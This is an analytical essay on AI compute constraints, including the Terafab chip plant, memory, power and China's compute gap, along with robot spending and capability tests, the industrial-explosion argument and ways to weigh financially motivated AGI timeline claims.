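Elon Musk's companies plan to get around the shortage by making their own chips. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes Terafab as a manufacturing complex meant to secure enough chips for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. The initial investment is $16.8 billion for 100 million square feet of manufacturing space (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*). Musk says it will be the largest building in the world (ABC News, *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory*, 2026).

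The only dates available for Terafab come from *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), a weak source published on a local news site. It gives a target of 2027 for test chips and a 2028 timeline for the project, with a possible expansion to $119 billion. In early October, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still described Terafab as a proposed facility.

If Terafab takes the usual four to five years from August 2026, it will produce chips in quantity in 2030 or 2031. Musk's record with Colossus is only a weak reason to expect it sooner, because xAI bought finished chips for Colossus and had to house, power and connect them. A new chip factory has to wait for equipment that other manufacturers also want, and its engineers then have to learn to make advanced chips with few defects, a skill TSMC has spent decades developing. Test chips in 2027 would show technical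 progress but add almost no compute. A forecast for 2028 should therefore count no compute from Terafab. The companies would also still need memory and electricity for any chips it made.

### Memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. The speed of this memory often limits how fast a chip can process requests.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model has a trillion weights, the numbers that make it up, which take up 500 gigabytes in compressed form. Each request uses only some of the weights, but once a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips is serving more than about 100 people, it has to read nearly all of them to produce everyone's next token (a word or piece of a word). The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so this takes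 500 ÷ 576,000 seconds, or about 0.9 milliseconds, whether it is serving 200 people or 800. For requests of ordinary length, the calculations take longer than reading the weights only when more than about 870 people share the rack.

Real systems fall well short of these speeds. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their theoretical calculating speed but only 30% of their memory speed, partly because chips also have to wait for data from one another. However, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the total memory speed of the world's AI chips was growing faster (4.1-fold a year) than their total calculating speed (3.4-fold). This can continue only if memory makers keep expanding production as fast as chip makers need.

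### Power

Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so a data centre that depends on a new one can wait longer for electricity than for chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the local grid could not supply enough power for Colossus 1, so xAI brought in mobile generators. xAI could finish in 122 days partly because it did not wait for the grid.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power capacity because chips have become more efficient. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, while the record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year. The number of calculations per watt has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

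Developers could also spread a training run over several sites so that no single grid has to supply all the power. They have done this at smaller scales, but it is still uncommon. If it becomes routine, the largest training run will depend less on the size of the largest data centre.

### Customers and researchers share the same chips

New chips do not speed up research if companies use all of them to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the capacity to produce them.

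Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if they all ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second for ordinary requests but only 500 million for very long ones, such as those of an agent working through a large body of code.

Demand is harder to measure. One of Epoch AI's estimates starts with the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. About 47% of those in a survey used AI daily, which would be about 14 million people worldwide. If each of them used as much AI as staff at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The estimate has a twentyfold range and leaves out everyone who is not a software engineer.

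If demand was at the top of that range at the end of 2025, capacity for ordinary requests was five times demand. If demand grows 10-fold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, that surplus will run out around mid-2027. For very long requests, demand would already have been eight times capacity at the end of 2025. Even the recent 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for running agents is less than half the estimated growth in demand.

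Demand cannot exceed supply for long, because developers raise prices, ration access or move customers to smaller models. Anthropic has cut usage limits at peak hours and rewarded customers for using its models at other times. Smaller models keep improving, so ordinary users may hardly notice being moved to them.

The effect on research could still be large. A developer might start with half its compute in research, as OpenAI did in 2025. If its total compute then triples from 1 unit to 3, but the compute it uses for customers grows fivefold, from 0.5 units to 2.5, research is left with the same 0.5 units as before. Microsoft has a similar problem because, as Herrera notes, it has to divide its capacity between partners and its own models. A developer that expects better models to bring in more money later has a reason to protect its research share, but may not be able to if it is short of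 cash.

### When money cannot buy compute

Chinese companies have customers, electricity and money to spend, but US export controls limit which chips and chipmaking equipment they can buy. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) identifies electricity as China's one advantage. China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Chips are much scarcer. Huawei, the country's largest AI chip developer, shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

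Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested which buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside, and estimated the capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

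Construction speed doesn't explain the gap. Workers began clearing the land at Huawei's Horinger site in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, a normal lead time for a data centre (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026). Comparing the site with a Google site in Nebraska shows the problem more clearly (Epoch AI, *Google Omaha*, 2026).

| | Huawei Horinger | Google Omaha |
|---|---|---|
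| H100-equivalents, autumn 2026 | 81,000 | 199,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 237 megawatts |
| Cost so far | $6.4 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $45,000 |
| Projected H100-equivalents, 2028 | 141,000 | 904,000 |
| Projected total cost, 2028 | $13.3 billion | $15.0 billion |

By 2028 the two sites will have cost similar amounts, but Google's should have more than six times the computing power. The usual conversion of about $38 billion per million H100-equivalents would therefore badly overestimate how much computing power Chinese spending on Huawei's chips buys.

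*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) argues that Huawei is unlikely to catch up because export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding. Memory is currently the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output will be about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, giving it 11 times as much overall, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

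Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips whenever they can get them.

Some Chinese companies avoided having to import Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer rent any of these chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation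 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That is a rare estimate of how a sudden loss of compute would affect a particular developer. Moonshot's progress would not necessarily halve, though, because models that come out less often may each improve by more. The rule also allows for licences, so Moonshot may keep some of its access, and it could train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

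## Judging spending on robots

Spending on robots adds little computing power, but it could still speed up AI development in three ways. Robots could gather data that improves AI models, earn money that their owners spend on AI, or supply cheap labour for building data centres, chip factories and more robots.

| Route | What would show it at work | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model trained on robot data beats an otherwise identical model at tasks that don't involve robots | Robot data improves robot control, with little sign of wider benefits |
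| Revenue | Profits from robots pay for a noticeable share of AI spending | Simple robots sell well, but Tesla's humanoid has no outside customers yet |
| Construction | Human working hours per data centre or per robot fall sharply | Robots do single steps, such as bricklaying and surveying |

At present, spending on data centres does more to advance robots than spending on robots does to advance AI. The data centre spending produces better general-purpose models, and these have made robots much more capable in the past few months.

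### Tesla's spending in 2026

Tesla began 2026 expecting about $20 billion of capital spending, raised that to more than $25 billion in April, and lowered it to "in excess of $20 billion" in October. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, found the change in the company's quarterly filing but not in the shareholder letter of the same day. Tesla had spent $13.0 billion by the end of September, so to reach even the lower figure it would have to spend about $7 billion in the last three months, more than in any earlier quarter.

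Tesla spent $4.7 billion in the third quarter, double the amount a year earlier, but analysts had expected about $7.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026). Timing explains part of the gap. Equipment and construction that Tesla had booked but not yet paid for rose from $2.63 billion to $3.67 billion during the quarter. Adding that increase gives about $5.8 billion, still well short of the forecast.

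Tesla did not say what it would spend less on. Its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, attributed the saving to efficient management of capital, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026). The investor Haris Khurshid replied that lower capex is good news only if it doesn't reduce future growth. He asked whether Tesla had moved spending between quarters or its projects were running late, and Tesla has published nothing that settles the question.

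Tesla also doesn't publish the share that goes to Optimus, its humanoid robot. The same budget pays for Optimus production lines, AI compute, lines for the Cybercab (a driverless taxi) and the Terafab chip factory. Compute probably takes a large part of it. Tesla had about 225 megawatts of AI training capacity installed in Texas and planned to reach 400 by the end of the year, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. At the typical $38 billion per gigawatt, the additional 175 megawatts would cost about $6.7 billion, nearly all of the minimum spending for the fourth quarter. Tesla may have already paid for some of those chips, which would leave more for Optimus. But the calculation suggests that much of what newspapers call Tesla's spending on "AI and robots" is ordinary data centre spending, which can be converted into chips in the usual way.

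The exact share of Tesla's budget that goes to Optimus hardly matters for the overall pace of AI. A quarter of the budget would be $5 billion, less than 1% of what the hyperscalers are expected to spend this year.

### Robots made and robots at work

A robot factory's capacity, its output and the useful work its robots do can differ greatly. Tesla's figures from October 2026 are mostly about capacity.

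| | Tesla's plan | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 20,000 a week, or a million a year | Early production at Fremont, California, with no count of robots made |
| Date for that rate | At least a year away, perhaps longer | Most of the equipment has arrived |
| Useful work | Dangerous, repetitive and round-the-clock industrial jobs | Tasks inside Tesla and data collection, with no figures for hours worked |
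| Outside customers | From about the end of 2027 | None |

Elon Musk told analysts that Optimus's design was still changing, its supply chain was incomplete, and its AI, safety, reliability and durability needed a lot more work. So Tesla has bought most of the machines to build a million robots a year before it has a finished robot to build. Capital spending is a poor guide to output in that situation. A better measure would be the number of robots that worked a full shift without help last month, which Tesla has not published.

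CATL, a Chinese battery maker, has better evidence of useful work. Its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs, and the company claims 99% reliability at human speed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, calls this notable because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. However, the evidence covers only one task in CATL's own factories, and CATL reported the figures itself.

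Another Chinese company, Unitree, already sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, while Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for the full-sized Optimus, according to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Taneja said in October that it was too early to judge whether Optimus would reach its target cost. Unitree has therefore brought a cheap robot body to market without a budget as large as Tesla's.

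Most of the robots that earn money today are not humanoids. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, most with limited autonomy. Its Vulcan arm picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. In a demonstration by the American company Figure, a humanoid sorted packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy, but at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. Rivière and Denain conclude that the humanoid shape is rarely the best one for an industrial job. Counting only humanoids would therefore miss most of the robot labour in use.

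Spending on robots is small compared with spending on data centres. Rivière and Denain estimate the industrial robot market at about $40 billion and warehouse robotics at $10 to $15 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend $40 billion on capex in about two and a half weeks.

### What the capability tests leave out

The best headline result of 2026 came from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Google DeepMind tested its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids. The robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the workflow and another moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted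 or the speed of the line.

Those omissions matter a lot. Suppose a robot attempts one pick a minute. At a 96% success rate, it fails more than twice an hour, and if someone has to fix each failure, the robot may not free up a worker at all. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots already exceed 99% and may reach 99.9%, which at the same speed would mean about one failure every 17 hours.

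The 96% also comes from a single task. In DeepMind's other tests, the same model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup 75% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). These were large gains over the previous model, which succeeded 29% of the time with the cup and never at the other two tasks. Because success rates varied so much between tasks, the result on brackets is a poor guide to how the model would do at a different job.

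A second test had general-purpose language models control a robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, the model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

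The average combines very uneven results across tasks. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. A simulator only approximates how real objects slip and bend, and its motors don't wear out.

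Tests on real hardware give lower scores, although the tasks also differ. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the previous Astra, which was two months older. The new model unfolded a T-shirt, a task that every model had failed in 143 earlier attempts, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

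Speed and cost are worse than the success rates suggest. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports another real-robot test, in which the top language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of AI usage. A person paid $30 an hour would have to work almost four hours to cost as much.

Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the top system would finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about $12 per task. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter of them. The slower projection is safer for planning because most of the recent jump came from two models that appeared within eight days. Still, the systems are clearly improving. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had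 to control a robot's joints directly.

Language models now take the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Across 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This correlation is the best evidence that data centre spending is improving robots. However, the newest leaders control robots far better than their coding scores predict, so coding ability is not the whole explanation. Playground suggests that the labs have also been training these models for robot use, but says its public results cannot confirm this.

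### Whether robot data improves AI

Most robots that handle objects learn from demonstrations. A person remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. The roboticist who devised the "Robot Olympics" explains this method in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. His Olympics were a set of household challenges meant to be beyond robots' abilities, such as turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence completed many of them within months, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks.

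The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids will not become dexterous this way, because people rely on touch and the recordings mostly leave it out. The Olympics results are evidence against a strong version of that claim. The event's inventor also assumed that the key and peanut butter tasks would need force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. Their average success rate on the Olympic tasks was only about 52%, however, so robots may still need touch to do such tasks reliably rather than just in a good demonstration.

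Tesla wants robots to generate their own data. Its cars collected driving data from the roads for years, but Optimus has no such fleet, so Musk plans to make 10,000 to 20,000 robots that practise tasks in the real world and in simulation. If each practised for 6,000 hours a year, together they would produce 60 to 120 million hours of experience a year, an enormous amount compared with nine hours a task. At 20,000 robots a week, Tesla could make the whole training fleet in a week, so the rest of that capacity only makes sense if people buy the robots.

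Musk also said that crowdsourced training data was not the main obstacle and that the AI's architecture still had many unsolved problems. If he is right, more robots would help less than better research, which depends on compute and researchers.

None of this shows that robot data makes AI better at anything except controlling robots. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, and comparing them on mechanical engineering or laboratory science. The limited evidence suggests that skill instead transfers from other tasks to robotics. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the first GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm, which painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge by the fifth attempt. People had tried Astra on robots because it had become so good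 at 3D modelling. The result did not require a fleet of humanoids, though robot data may have played some part, since OpenAI has robotics staff.

### Whether robots can pay for AI

Tesla's cars currently pay for its robots. Cars brought in $20.6 billion of its $28.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter.

If Tesla sold a million Optimus robots a year at $20,000 each with a 20% profit margin, it would earn $4 billion, about half a percent of this year's hyperscaler capex. Renting out a million robots for 6,000 hours a year each at $10 an hour would bring in $60 billion in revenue, three times Tesla's 2026 capex. But customers would pay that rate only for a robot that worked at near human speed with little supervision, and Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Tesla plans to start outside deliveries around the end of 2027, so Optimus will contribute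 nothing to AI budgets before 2028.

### Robots that build more robots

Robots could affect AI development most by speeding up construction, but this route also has the weakest evidence today. Building sites change constantly, which makes them much harder for robots than warehouses. Even with faster construction, data centres would have to wait for chips and power, which limits the benefit to AI.

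In *The Industrial Explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) make the much bolder argument that output would grow exponentially if robots did all the work. A company that builds a second factory today also has to find workers for it, because factories can't make workers. With robots doing all the work, factories could make their own workers, which would build more factories to make more robots.

An invented example shows how fast this could go. Suppose that a robot, together with its share of the factory, takes 8,000 hours of human-speed labour to make, and that each robot works 6,000 hours a year. If every robot spends all its time making more:

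growth rate = 6,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.75 a year

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.92 years, or about 11 months

A robot working alone would need 16 months to make a copy of itself. A large stock of robots would double sooner because new robots start helping as soon as they are finished. The result depends heavily on assumptions that this simple calculation leaves out.

| Change to the example | Doubling time |
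|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| Six months pass before the labour produces a working robot | 15 months |
| A fifth of the robots wear out each year | 15 months |
| Half of the robots do other work | 22 months |
| Robots work at a third of human speed | 33 months |
| A third of human speed, and a fifth wear out each year | 14 years |
| A tenth of human speed, and a fifth wear out each year | Never, because the stock shrinks |

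The last two rows use the range of speeds that Rivière and Denain found. Even if robots working at those speeds could do every task in the supply chain, they would struggle to build enough robots to replace themselves, let alone increase their numbers. Robots are getting faster, though. Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor, and machines designed for one job can already match people's speed.

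Binder replaces the invented numbers with American government statistics from 2017 on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and control machines well enough to do the physical work too, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

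Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. An economy of robots could not necessarily double that fast, because robots need buildings, machines and electricity to work with, and these make up most of what the economy would have to copy. For the same reason, making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate Binder calculates.

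#### Materials, energy and machine tools

The 11-month figure holds only if everything else the robots need grows equally fast. Raw materials look like the least serious problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so ore could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Finished parts are a more immediate concern. A shortage of suitable motors or chips can stop robot production even when metal is plentiful, and AI developers are already straining the industry that makes the chips.

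Electricity generation grows more slowly than the robots in the example. In Binder's model of a realistic build-out, generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A small robot industry can grow faster than the grid for a while. If it started with 1% of a country's electricity and doubled every 11 months, it would use 32% of the original supply after about four and a half years. By then it would be competing with data centres for nearly every new power plant.

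Binder acknowledges that machine tools, which cut and shape parts for other machines, would be scarce from the start. Fast production lines also need many specialised machines that are expensive to design. *Toward deep automation* predicts that AI will do much of that design work, while computer-controlled cutting tools and 3D printers make the unusual parts. That seems plausible, but production can be slow to ramp up even when most of the equipment is in place. Tesla has most of the equipment to build a million robots a year and still expects to need at least another year to reach that rate.

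For these reasons, Binder does not expect yearly doubling to begin immediately. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, but the economy's total output would take several years to double for the first time.

#### Objections to the argument

The most important objection is that the AI it requires does not exist. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to doing everything people do, and the input-output calculation does not estimate when they will be.

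Another objection is that some jobs will be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is right, but if people still had to do half the tasks, production could only double. Former office workers would also need time to retrain for jobs such as wiring a substation. The 2026 tests suggest that the share of physical tasks robots cannot do reliably is still far above one in 20.

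Governments might also refuse to allow such growth. Binder answers that a place that banned the robots would end up poorer and militarily weaker than one that allowed them. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, but it is much less certain than the calculation about materials. Even a few years of slow permits would matter to a forecast for 2030.

Hadshar and Davidson expect an industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly than an explosion in AI software. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and AI chips about every two years, while robot technology may take one to four years. Building a robot also takes longer than changing a program. If they are right, self-expanding robot production cannot make AI that does human cognitive work arrive sooner, because it cannot begin without that AI.

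The effect of spending on robots would come later and might not look like an acceleration at first. An economy that doubles every year grows more slowly than the world's stock of AI compute, which now grows about 2.5-fold a year. But compute can grow that fast only while AI takes a rising share of the world's money, power and factory capacity. Robots that build factories and power plants could let compute keep doubling after that share stops rising.

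## Weighing timeline claims from people with money at stake

Elon Musk, who plans to build a million robots a year at Tesla, stands to receive more Tesla shares once the company has delivered a million robots. Most people whose AI predictions make the news have a financial stake, because they sell models or chips or need investors to pay for the next data centre. But they also see unreleased models and internal results, so a forecaster who ignored them would lose information.

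A claim such as "AGI within two years" takes five steps to check:

1. Fix the definition and the date. Write down what would have to happen, and by which day, for the speaker to be right.
2. List what the speaker gains or loses, both from being believed and from turning out to be right.
3. Look for costly action that matches the words, especially anything the speaker would regret if AGI took another ten years.
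4. Check how the speaker's earlier dated predictions turned out, preferably predictions of the same kind.
5. Compare the claim with forecasts from people who have less at stake, and check their record too.

### Definitions and dates

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Without one, no evidence could prove either of them wrong. Naming a test helps, but it may not settle the matter, because the score can depend on the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goals for itself, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved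 the model's reasoning between requests.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, distinguishes a "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from a "full AGI", which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Two people with the same forecast could therefore give dates for "AGI" that are three to six years apart because they define the term differently.

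Dates in forecasts can also be ambiguous. "By 2028" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, and "in two years" depends on when the remark was made. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term. That sets a firm deadline of January 2029 but doesn't define AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about both the date and the capability. He said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything, a forecast that has a year left to run. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes both men.

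### What optimists gain

Companies have the plainest motive to predict fast progress when they are raising money. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic, which was seeking billions of dollars, had told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch them. An investor who believed this had a strong reason to invest soon. Anthropic may have been sincere, but a forecast of slower progress would have done much less to help it raise money.

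Share prices don't always rise when an executive says AGI is near. In the August 2026 note telling staff he was stepping down as chief executive, Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, also said that AGI was close. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 5%. Investors apparently cared more about the change of leadership, or about a flagship model that was months late, than about the forecast. Talk of AGI probably matters more to the price of a company whose value depends on products it doesn't yet sell.

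Tesla is the best example, because its shareholders have tied Musk's pay to such products. In November 2025 they approved an award of up to about 12% of the company in twelve parts, worth roughly $1 trillion if he earned all of it. Musk earns each part by reaching one target for Tesla's market value, from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and one operational target. The operational targets include a million robots delivered, a million robotaxis in commercial service, ten million subscriptions to Tesla's self-driving software and several levels of profit.

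Musk meets the market value targets if investors believe in Tesla's future for long enough, because Tesla averages the value over months. He meets the robot target only if Tesla delivers robots, but he has ten years to do it, so he loses none of the award if he promises robots for next year and delivers them three years later. The award therefore gives him a reason to build the robots and a reason to keep investors excited in the meantime.

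#### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a reason to say it had built AGI and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Microsoft had paid for rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. In December 2024, *The Information* reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as a system able to produce about $100 billion in profit.

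| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What a finding of AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel has to verify it | OpenAI's revenue-share payments end, and so do Microsoft's rights to research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030 |
| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

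The companies said as late as February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed, but they dropped the clause two months later (Willison, 2026). Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft now profits mainly as a large OpenAI shareholder, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, so it also benefits from good news about OpenAI's technology.

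The revision makes later statements easier to interpret. Brockman said "we're there" five months after the clause was removed, so he wasn't trying to free OpenAI from its payments. But he was launching a product, which also gave him an incentive to say it.

### What sceptics gain

Under the old contract, Microsoft had the clearest reason to play AI down. A developer that fears regulation also has a motive to describe its models as ordinary tools, and companies that sell human expertise have a motive to doubt AI's abilities. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company objected to reports that its forecasters were "bullish" about AI beating them on ForecastBench, a test that compares the forecasts of AI models and people. The Forecasting Research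 Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best models had probably matched superforecasters by July. That result doesn't refute Good Judgment's complaint, which was about how others had described a survey. But readers have the same reason to discount the company's doubts about AI forecasting as they have to discount Nvidia's enthusiasm for AI.

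Short sellers make money when share prices fall. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir in November 2025. News reports valued the Palantir bet at $912 million, the value of the shares his options covered, but Burry said he had paid only about $9.2 million for it. He then started a paid newsletter, so he also has a financial interest in keeping subscribers. A short seller who says that Nvidia is overpriced is not making a claim about when AGI will arrive, because AI shares can collapse while the technology keeps improving.

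### What American law requires

American law is much stricter about companies' statements about the present than about their forecasts. In investor lawsuits, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a listed company whose forecast proved wrong if the company labeled it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, partly because some of them concerned future plans.

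This protection covers private lawsuits, not action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. But the SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned claims about what a product already did. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misstated how they used AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, which had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors AI was completing purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. An executive therefore takes a much bigger legal risk by saying "our robot does this job" than by saying "our robot will do this job next year", so claims about what a product already does deserve more weight.

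Congress excluded initial public offerings from the 1995 protection, which therefore did not cover the prospectuses that Anthropic and SpaceX filed in 2026. A company can be liable for a false statement in a prospectus even if nobody meant to deceive. Lawyers therefore cut dates and add every serious risk they can think of, so a prospectus doesn't reliably show what the company privately expects. A chief executive who predicts AGI in two years and then signs a prospectus full of warnings may still believe his prediction, because the warnings would be there either way.

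Figures for what has already happened are more useful. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a site that grades well-known predictions, scores it as a miss. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, up from just over 80% in May. So even at Anthropic, reaching 90% took between 14 and 18 months. Amodei got the date wrong, but AI did come to write most of the company's code, an idea many people thought absurd when he made the forecast. Readers can check Musk's promises about xAI against the figures that its owner, SpaceX, has to report.

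### Musk's predictions

Musk has given dates for self-driving cars and robots for a decade, which makes his record easy to check.

| Made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and a safety monitor in each |
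| July 2024 | Useful humanoids working at Tesla in 2025, and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | No outside customers by October 2026 |
| Late 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
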